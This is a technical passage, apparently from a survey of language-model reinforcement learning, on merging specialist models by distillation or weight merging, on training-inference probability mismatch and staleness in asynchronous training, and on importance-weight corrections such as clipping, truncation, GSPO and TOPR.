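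The student's starting point also mattered. Reflection AI first fine-tuned it on both teachers' training examples and on responses the teachers had written. This alone did not bring the student up to the teachers' level, but the team found the teachers' responses important for reaching that level later. *Train4Merge* (2026) suggests that students also benefit when the teachers' weights are close to the student's starting weights. In its experiments, teachers trained by reinforcement learning had moved less far from those weights than teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning, and they produced stronger students.

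### What Beam's merged model lost and kept

Reflection AI compared the student with its teachers on 15 benchmarks. The table shows some of them, including all four where the student scored below a teacher.

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
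| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual calibration) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The largest loss was 3.2 points on DeepSWE, and the other three losses were below one point. The 9.1-point gain on τ³-Banking fits the decision to train tool use with both teachers, since the task needs both long reasoning and attention to a customer's instructions. Reflection AI compared the student with the teachers but not with a single model trained on all the rewards together, so the results show that the merger worked but not whether it worked better than joint training.

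A merged model might also have learned to behave like one teacher or the other depending on how the prompt looks. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. Reasoning scores did not fall significantly, but the model sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment teacher.

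### When one domain crowds out another

Distillation succeeded at Beam's scale, but it may not merge skills evenly by default. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained three teachers from one 3-billion-parameter model, for mathematics, code and instruction following, and then tried several ways of combining them. The last column gives the share of the teachers' average improvement that each combined model recovered.

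| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 0% |
| Three separate teachers | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 100% |
| One reinforcement run on all three | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 49.3% |
| Average of the teachers' weights | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 32.9% |
| Sum of the teachers' weight changes | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 71.7% |
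| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 35.6% |
| Rebalanced distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 83.4% |

Plain distillation did worse than training on all three domains together. Disagreement between the teachers did not appear to be the main cause. The loss was averaged over tokens, which gave little weight to instruction following. It accounted for 20.3% of the prompts, but its responses were short and supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient. The student also improved at different speeds in different domains, which shifted the balance further. It was updated several times on each batch without recalculating its own probabilities, so part of the signal was out of date.

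Gao and colleagues corrected each of these faults. They gave each domain a set share of the token weight, moved weight towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Together these changes more than doubled the recovered gain, and instruction following benefited most.

Beam's loss also averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a 200-token reply has 1% of the influence of a 20,000-token solution. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* averages within each response first, which gives the two equal influence. Beam's student didn't get worse at following instructions, so the imbalance doesn't always do harm. A developer can still measure each domain's share of the tokens before training and correct it if necessary. Gao and colleagues used only checkable rewards, so their experiment doesn't show whether a teacher trained on preferences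 would be harder to merge with one trained on a checker.

Distillation can also erode skills that none of the teachers covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes NVIDIA's remedy for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was to use an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher for those skills.

### Merging weights directly

Developers can also merge specialists without further training. The *K2-Horizon* team trained five experts from its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, and combined their weight changes in a few minutes. For most weights, the method averaged a change only over the experts that had made it, so a change unique to one expert kept its full size. On τ³-Banking, the starting model scored 11.0, the tool-use expert 24.0 and the merged model 19.5, so merging kept about 65% of the gain. On a web research benchmark, the merged model scored 68.1, compared with 59.2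 for the starting model and 62.5 for the search expert. The score on Terminal-Bench, for which the team had trained no expert, also rose from 37.8 to 46.1 after merging.

These results suggest that skills learned in one domain can help in another, and that strictly separating their training might prevent this. Bhaskar and colleagues found that, within a single run, long reasoning also helps when the reward comes from preferences. They had models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reason at length before answering chat prompts, as models trained with checkers do, and rewarded the answers with a preference scorer. These models scored 3 to 7 points higher on three chat benchmarks than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and 1 to 3 points higher on tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge.

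### Which design to choose

The strongest argument for a single run that chooses the scorer by prompt is that it is simple and often works. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared joint training with separate teachers for four models, each with two sets of domains. In all eight cases the joint run recovered most of the teachers' gains, and on two of the models it approached or exceeded the teachers. Merging weights recovered 99.0% of the gains on an 8-billion-parameter model and 87.3% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. These results and those of *Open-MOPD* show that distillation does not always beat the simpler methods.

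Training in separate stages makes sense when one reward should apply only briefly, as in DeepSeek-R1, or when learning one skill prepares the model for the next. It requires a full set of evaluations after every stage, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows that the best order of stages can change with the model.

Separate models are most useful when the rewards need different schedules or different teams. If the preference scorer is faulty, the developer can retrain the teacher that learned from it and repeat the merger without repeating the compute-heavy training on checkable tasks. In a joint run, a change to one domain may force the developer to retune the entire run. With separate models, however, the developer has to train and store each one and run another stage to combine them. That stage takes a lot of compute when the student has to complete long agent tasks, and *Replay, Don't Resample*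 explores training the student on the experts' saved rollouts instead. For a small model with compatible tasks, a joint run is the sensible baseline, and a merger should beat it on the weakest domain as well as on average.

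## Where off-policy data comes from and how to measure it

Whichever design a developer chooses, the policy learns from text it generated earlier, and the update formulas need the probability each token had at that time. In a large run, the trainer's own probabilities differ from these for two reasons. The weights change between generation and training, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities even from the same weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, separate the two effects by splitting the logarithm of the importance ratio:

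$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}}}_{\text{policy updates}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{then}}}{\mu}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability the generation software gave the token when sampling it, $\pi_{\text{then}}$ is the probability the training software computes from the same weights, and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the probability it computes from the current weights. If these are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.54, the log ratio is 0.077, to which updates contribute +0.097 and mismatch contributes −0.020.

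### Lag from the training schedule

The simplest source of lag is taking several updates on one round of rollouts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. That lag has a fixed limit, because each new round is generated with the latest weights.

In asynchronous training, the lag depends on how long each rollout takes and how long it then waits to be used for training. Many systems also change the weights in the middle of a rollout, an approach associated with PipelineRL. The generation software loads each new version as it arrives and continues the unfinished text. The newest tokens then come from recent weights, but the start of a long rollout may be many versions older than its end, so the software has to record a version for every token. If it also keeps the internal state it computed under the old weights, the later tokens come from a mixture of old and new versions that no single version would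 produce.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide a rollout's average lag into two parts:

$$\bar k=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $v_t$ is the version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the rollout finishes, and $j$ is its version when it uses the rollout. Suppose version 10 writes half of a rollout and version 14 writes the rest, and the trainer uses it at version 17. The generation lag is 2, the waiting lag is 3 and the total is 5. Faster generation reduces only the generation part, and can increase the waiting part if the trainer can't keep up.

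### Different probabilities from identical weights

Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) drew attention to the mismatch. They loaded the same 32-billion-parameter model into vLLM, a popular generation program, and FSDP, a training program, and compared the token probabilities. Some differed greatly; for certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Training that developers believed to be on-policy was therefore off-policy.

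The cause is rounding. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 and rounding gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The order of addition changes the result, and generation and training software add in different orders because each is optimised for its own task.

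The order of addition can vary even within one program. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to the number of requests a server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPUs split sums differently at different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce different outputs depending on how many other requests are running. Zhang, Ding and colleagues identify two other causes, the number of GPUs that share a layer and the type of GPU. Thinking Machines obtained zero divergence between generation and training, and a stable run, by using software whose results do not depend on batch size. A run with neither this software nor a correction in the loss became unstable.

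*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switches the number format from BF16 to FP16 instead. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its steps are eight times finer. In the example above, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. On real rollouts, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller than with BF16.

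A test of the effect on training used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. A plain policy-gradient method in FP16 reached 99%. The best correction in BF16 remained stable but reached 95%, and scored 34% on the 2024 AIME, versus 39% for FP16.

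Changing the format also changes the precision of the gradients, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the collapse. When Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 and raised only the generation precision to the 32-bit format FP32, the run was also stable, which suggests that the mismatch was the cause. But generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 avoids this slowdown but can't represent numbers above about 65,000, which Qi and colleagues warn could be an engineering problem for extremely large models.

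The most direct test keeps the algorithm the same and makes the generation and training programs agree exactly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation program that uses the same model code and GPU kernels (low-level routines) as the trainer. The kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model with one update per batch, so there was no lag from old weights. With vLLM, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the AIME score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534, which shows that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

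Identical kernels remove the mismatch completely, but fixing the order of operations makes them somewhat slower. Developers of the largest models usually keep separate, faster software and reduce the biggest differences one by one.

### Experts that flip

Mixture-of-experts models amplify small rounding differences. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few it scores highest. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router selects, so the token passes through different weights.

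Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers choose different experts in training and inference. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, then ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed between the two runs by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a dense 8-billion-parameter model, which has no router.

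*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division between ordinary rounding and changes in which experts are chosen. In a dense model, the differences between training and inference were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were equally small, but a minority were very large, and these became more common when the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

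The remedy is *routing replay*. The generation software records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert receives:

$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the generation software selected expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the trainer's own score for that expert. Suppose a router selects two experts, and the trainer scores A, B and C at 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001. Left alone, it would choose A and C. If the generation software chose A and B, the trainer uses those, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because the weights depend on the trainer's scores, the router can still learn.

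An earlier form of replay used the choices the trainer made with the old weights. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), this prevents flips caused by policy updates, while replaying the generation software's choices also prevents flips caused by rounding. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, replaying the generation software's choices halved the divergence and brought it close to the dense model's. Without this replay, GRPO collapsed at step 120 in one setting, and they report that replay prevented such collapses.

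The value of routing replay varies between runs. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of the same name, found that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but reward followed the same path with and without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, notes that the effect may be small in asynchronous runs because they have many other sources of mismatch. The routing records are also large. A model with 48 layers and eight active experts per token needs 384 numbers, or about 1.5 kilobytes, for every token, so a 32,000-token rollout carries about 49 megabytes. Handling this data made each step 32% longer in the verl library but only 1.9% longer in Relax, which moves it more efficiently. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) found routing replay in five of seven open-source training frameworks.

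For Beam, Reflection AI combined replay with two other measures. It froze the router's weights during reinforcement learning, although the router could still select different experts because its inputs changed. It also used FP32 in both programs for the router, the final layer that produces token scores, and the running total to which each layer adds its output. Small errors there can change which experts are selected or affect every later layer. Qi and colleagues note that using FP32 in the final layer alone had failed to prevent collapse in earlier work.

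### Tokens the sampler could not choose

Many developers exclude very unlikely tokens during generation. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Reflection AI used a threshold of 0.99, because in a long rollout even one bizarre token can spoil a tool call or derail the reasoning.

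If the trainer ignores this step, it compares probabilities on different scales. When the kept tokens hold 99% of the probability, rescaling raises each one's probability by about 1%, so the importance ratio is 0.99 even with identical weights and no numerical error. Over 1,000 such tokens, the product of the ratios is about 0.00004. Importance ratios also cannot fully correct for excluded tokens, because the sampler never produces them, though the trainer may give them some probability. Yang, Shi and colleagues avoid both problems by turning nucleus sampling off.

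Reflection AI followed a method from DeepSeek-V3.2 that keeps nucleus sampling. The generation software saves the set of allowed tokens at every position, and the trainer rescales its own probabilities over the same set:

$$\tilde\pi(v)=\frac{\pi(v)}{\sum_{w\in\mathcal N_t}\pi(w)}\quad\text{for } v\in\mathcal N_t$$

Here $\mathcal N_t$ is the saved set at position $t$. With equal weights and exact arithmetic, the ratio is now 1, though policy updates and rounding can still move it away from 1. Tokens outside the set receive no direct gradient at that position.

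### Measuring the divergence

The standard measure is the KL divergence per token between the generation and training probabilities. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) estimates it on the tokens that the generation software sampled and reports it in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An unmodified vLLM in BF16 had a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token in its setup. Ma and colleagues use the estimate $u-\log u-1$ from GRPO's penalty, with $u=\pi/\mu$. When the two probabilities are close, the divergence is about half the average squared log ratio:

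$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\log u)^2\big]$$

A value of 0.0008 therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 4% in a token's probability. Small values also add up over a rollout, so at 0.0008 nats per token, a 5,000-token response has a divergence of 4 nats.

An average can hide a few extreme tokens, so developers also need to track the largest differences or the share beyond a fixed ratio. These ratios need care, because the same disagreement has a different effect on likely and unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues write the ratio of the trainer's probability $p$ to the generation software's as

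$$\frac{p}{\mu}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two log-odds. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the ratio is 1.32 for a token with $p=0.5$ but only 1.006 for one with $p=0.99$. In their measurements, the spread of $\varepsilon$ changed by less than a factor of two between the most and least certain tokens, which makes it a fairer measure of software disagreement than the ratio itself.

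The choice of probability for the denominator also matters. Many trainers recompute the old probability with their own software, which leaves the mismatch out of the importance ratio. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while KL estimates based on the recomputed probabilities stayed almost flat. In a second run, which used the probabilities recorded during generation, the estimates rose noticeably. That run also degraded, so using the recorded probabilities helps detect the problem but doesn't fix it by itself.

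### Beam's measurements

Reflection AI published unusually detailed figures for a large asynchronous run on 10,500 GB300 GPUs. The run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. About one step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Waiting six hours on a fifth of the steps would have limited the run to 560 steps in four weeks, even if the other steps had taken no time.

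Reflection AI therefore sent new weights to the generation software after every update and let unfinished rollouts continue with those weights. The tokens used for training were five versions old on average. The median divergence between the sampling and training policies was $2.2\times10^{-4}$ nats per token. Just after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current weights, it was $8.7\times10^{-5}$, which is the mismatch that remained without any lag after the replay and precision measures.

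Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of the effect of staleness:

$$\frac{2.2\times10^{-4}-0.87\times10^{-4}}{2.2\times10^{-4}}\approx 0.60$$

Staleness therefore accounts for about 60% of the measured divergence and the software for about 40%. The subtraction is reasonable if the two parts of the log ratio are uncorrelated, because their average squares then add. It also assumes that the mismatch just after a restart is typical of the whole run. This may not be exactly true, because short rollouts finish first, so the early batches may contain different text.

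The 60% describes squared differences. The root-mean-square change in a token's log-probability was about 0.016 from staleness and 0.013 from the software, so the two effects were similar in size. Reflection AI also reports a mean absolute difference of 0.0085, well below the root-mean-square difference of 0.021 that the total divergence implies. This suggests that most tokens barely changed and a minority changed much more.

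| Model and conditions | KL divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, dense, same weights | 0.00064 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same weights | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same weights, with routing replay | 0.00075 |
| Beam, just after a restart | 0.000087 |
| Beam, tokens five versions old on average | 0.00022 |

The Qwen3 figures are from Ma and colleagues. Beam's divergence with stale data was about a third of the dense Qwen3 model's with no stale data. The models and texts differ, so the exact ratio means little. But the number of versions a run lags by is a poor guide to how far off-policy its data is, because careless numerics can matter more than five small updates.

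### How asynchronous systems limit lag

A system can limit lag by controlling generation, reordering rollouts, or discarding some of them. According to Li and colleagues, AReaL, an early fully asynchronous system, restricts how far generation can run ahead of training and uses older rollouts first. DORA, a more recent system, allows only a fixed range of policy versions at a time and moves the range forward once it has collected every rollout from the oldest version. A tighter limit keeps the data fresher but can leave GPUs waiting. PipelineRL-style in-flight updates reduce the lag of new tokens but don't cap the lag of old ones.

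Li and colleagues found that much of the lag was avoidable, because finished rollouts were piling up in a queue. If the queue holds 1,440 rollouts and each update uses 144, a new rollout waits ten updates on average. The surplus doesn't make training any faster, since the trainer is already fully occupied. Their method, PACE, discards a share of the finished rollouts that depends on the surplus:

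$$r=\frac{N-N_{\text{target}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number in the queue and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the desired number. If the queue is at or below the target, PACE discards nothing. It smooths $r$ over time and removes the rollouts with the highest values of

$$K=K_{\text{wait}}+F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the waiting and generation lags. The factor $F$, between 0 and 1, depends on how much the policy has really changed on that text. When new weights arrive during a rollout, the system recomputes the probabilities of the tokens written so far and compares them with the recorded ones. A rollout at the 30th percentile of change has only 3% of its generation lag counted, and one at the 70th percentile has 97%.

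With an 8-billion-parameter model, PACE's best checkpoint averaged 41.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for plain asynchronous training, which doesn't discard data, and 41.1% for synchronous training. On six GPUs, a step took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 with plain asynchronous training and 97 with synchronous training. PACE's lead over plain asynchronous training was larger on problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could run code, at 47.9% to 29.2%. But PACE used four GPUs for generation in that test and plain asynchronous training used two, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

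### What discarding slow rollouts does to the data

Hard problems often need longer rollouts, so a rule that discards old or slow rollouts also removes hard problems. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they ranked rollouts by total lag, with $F$ fixed at 1. Late in training, the training reward was higher than in the synchronous run, but the average benchmark score was lower (39.2% against 41.1%). In a separate test with a fixed policy, groups with lower accuracy tended to have greater lag, so the higher training reward may have come partly from easier problems. PACE's factor $F$ reduces this bias by keeping long rollouts on which the policy has barely changed.

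Time limits have a similar effect. Reflection AI set a deadline for each type of task, discarded rollouts that exceeded it, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and 2% of easy rollouts and 30% of hard ones miss the deadline. Discarding single rollouts lowers the hard prompts' share of the data from 50% to 42%. If the trainer also requires six finished rollouts out of eight, hard prompts supply 36% of the remaining groups, and if it requires all eight, only 6%. (These figures treat the rollouts in a group as independent.)

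The bias also affects what the policy learns from a single prompt. If a slow method solves a problem more often than a quick one but regularly misses the deadline, the policy learns too little from the slow method's successes because many never reach the trainer. Giving late rollouts a reward of zero would be worse, because GRPO would then discourage the slow method. Separate deadlines for each type of task prevent slow domains from disappearing altogether, but they don't remove the bias between easy and hard problems within a domain. A developer can measure that bias by comparing the earlier success rates of prompts whose groups are kept and prompts whose groups are dropped.

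## Correcting the update for stale data

Discarding the oldest rollouts limits the lag but doesn't remove it, so the trainer still learns from text that a slightly different policy wrote. In principle, the importance ratio corrects for this exactly. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from the expected reward of the current policy $\pi$ and rewrites it as an average over rollouts from the behaviour policy $\mu$:

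$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,R(x,y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_t \rho_t$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$. A rollout that the current policy $\pi$ is twice as likely to generate as the old policy $\mu$ counts double. The average is correct no matter how old the data is, as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to everything $\pi$ can generate.

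### Why the exact ratio fails

A training batch is a small sample, and a few rollouts with huge weights can dominate it. Beam's median divergence of $2.2\times10^{-4}$ nats per token is low, but over a rollout of 10,000 tokens it adds up to 2.2 nats. Suppose the logarithm of $w$ is roughly normal with variance $s^2$. The weights must average 1 under $\mu$, which puts the mean of the logarithm at $-s^2/2$. The divergence is minus that mean, so $s^2=4.4$. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give an equally precise average, is then this share of the real number:

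$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}=e^{-s^2}=e^{-4.4}\approx\frac{1}{81}$$

A batch of 512 rollouts has an effective sample size of only about six because the importance weights are so uneven. The median weight is 0.11, and one rollout in 44 has a weight above 7.

The calculation assumes the median divergence is typical of every token, and 10,000 tokens is only an illustrative length. The normal curve is reasonable if many tokens each contribute a little, but a few extreme tokens would make it a poor fit. Length matters more than these details. At the same divergence per token, rollouts of 1,000 tokens keep 64% of their effective sample size, while rollouts of 32,000 tokens keep less than a millionth.

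### Correcting one token at a time

The Qwen team shows how the usual token-level loss approximates the exact one. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, the product is close to a sum:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

Putting the sum in place of the product, and the advantage $A$ in place of the reward, gives the gradient

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

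Each token now has its own ratio, and there is no long product. The approximation is biased because it ignores every term that multiplies two or more $\delta$ values. For the earlier example of a thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01, the exact weight is about 21,000, while the approximation gives 11. The approximation is accurate only when the two policies are close, so both the lag and the training-inference mismatch have to be small.

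A token's ratio corrects only for how often the old policy sampled that token. The old policy also generated the text before the token and the later text that determined the reward, and the ratio doesn't correct for either.

Theory offers little reassurance about the size of this error. Yang and colleagues, in *Stale but Stable*, use a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward $J$:

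$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L-4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}(t)\Big],\qquad D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|\rho-1|$$

$L$ is the gain that the token-level loss predicts, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved between tokens. Beam's mean absolute difference of 0.0085 in log-probability implies a $D_{\text{TV}}$ of about 0.004 per token. Over 10,000 tokens with $\xi=1$, the penalty is about 170, but the reward can't fall by more than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same objection to classical bounds, whose penalty grows with the square of the length. The support for most of these corrections is therefore experimental.

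### The open side of clipping

PPO and GRPO weight each token's gradient by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the gradient only when this ratio has moved too far in the direction the token's advantage favours. If a token has a negative advantage and a ratio above 1, its probability has risen when it should have fallen, so the clip doesn't apply and the weight has no upper limit.

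Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.05. The ratio is 50, which turns an advantage of −0.58 into −29. The update correctly lowers the token's probability, but this one token has as much weight as 50 ordinary ones. Small policy updates rarely produce such ratios, but routing changes in a mixture-of-experts model can.

The table gives the factor that multiplies $A\,\nabla\log\pi$ for a token under several rules.

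| Rule | Good rollout, ratio 0.7 | Good, 1.5 | Good, 50 | Bad rollout, ratio 0.7 | Bad, 1.5 | Bad, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO or GRPO clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Weight capped at 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Clip and cap together | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Mask outside 0.5 to 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 |

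### Capping the weight

*Truncated importance sampling* replaces $\rho$ with $\min(\rho, C)$. Yao and colleagues proposed it for language models to address training-inference mismatch. The cap limits the noise any one token can add, but it gives too little weight to tokens that the current policy favours far more than the old one did. Developers can use it alongside clipping. The Qwen team set $C$ to 5.

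In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to write olympiad proofs, and discarded rollouts more than four updates old. They did not test the run without the correction, so the correction's contribution is unknown.

CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, drops clipping and keeps only the cap:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_i\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big]$$

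$T$ is the total number of tokens, and sg means that the trainer treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Every token contributes to the update. In a good rollout, PPO ignores a token whose ratio has reached 1.5, while CISPO continues to raise its probability. This preserves the information from that token, but the loss no longer limits how far its probability can rise, so the learning rate and the age limit on data have to restrain the policy.

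### One weight for the whole rollout

GSPO, from the Qwen team, averages the log ratios over the rollout and gives every token the same weight:

$$s(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\rho_t\Big)$$

GSPO then clips $s$ as PPO clips $\rho$, so it keeps or drops each rollout as a whole. The averaging makes $s$ very close to 1. In the 10,000-token example, the log of the exact weight has a mean of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Dividing by the length gives $\log s$ a mean of −0.00022 and a standard deviation of 0.00021. GSPO therefore hardly reweights the rollouts and mainly filters them.

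This also explains its tiny clipping limits, which the original paper set at around $10^{-4}$. A single token with a ratio of 1,000 raises $s$ by only 0.07% in a rollout of this length. Occasional routing changes therefore have little effect on the update, but they also would not trigger a limit of 0.4%.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), or TOPR, treats good and bad rollouts differently:

$$w_{\text{TOPR}}(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rollout is good}\\ \min(w(y),\,1) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

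Training on a good rollout resembles supervised fine-tuning and can only raise the rollout's probability to 1, but training against a bad rollout can lower its log-probability without limit. TOPR's taper shrinks the update from a bad rollout as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. In experiments on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, TOPR stays stable without a KL penalty.

TOPR's weight still depends on the exact ratio of the whole rollout, which is a problem for long rollouts. Under the same normal assumption, bad rollouts keep an average of 74% of their weight at 1,000 tokens and 29% at 10,000. The balance between rewarding success and penalising failure therefore changes with length, and the TOPR experiments found that the balance of good and bad examples matters.

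### Removing outliers

*Masked importance sampling* drops tokens or rollouts whose importance ratio lies outside a chosen range. When it masks both high and low ratios regardless of the advantage, it removes the terms with high ratios and negative advantages, which PPO's clip leaves unbounded. But it also discards updates that would have moved the policy back towards the one that generated the data, which PPO is designed to keep.

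*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) introduced M2PO, which sets a limit for the whole batch instead of for each token. Li and colleagues describe it as constraining the second moment of the importance weights, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. This quantity appears in the effective-sample-size formula, so limiting it prevents the effective sample from becoming too small. If 999 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 30, the effective sample is 558 tokens, and masking the outlier raises it to 999. A batch limit can therefore leave nearly all tokens alone, whereas a fixed clip removes many harmless ones when the data is stale.

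*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* excludes an entire rollout if any token breaks its divergence limit. Removing only that token's gradient isn't enough, because the method's guarantees depend on the largest divergence at any token and the rollout still passed through that point. Excluding whole rollouts yields the first guarantees of steady improvement that remain meaningful for long rollouts, but it also biases training against them. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token rollouts survive but only about 37% of 10,000-token rollouts do. Hard problems would lose the most data, as they do when a system discards slow rollouts.

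### Moving and resizing the trust region

Ordinary PPO uses the same old policy as the denominator of the weight that corrects for sampling and as the centre of the *trust region*, the range within which the loss allows the policy to move. These two uses conflict when the data is stale. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy that generated it, 0.15 under a recent version, and 0.16 now. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is 1.6, so PPO blocks any further increase, even though the latest updates have barely changed the token's probability.

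Decoupled PPO, from *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), uses two policies:

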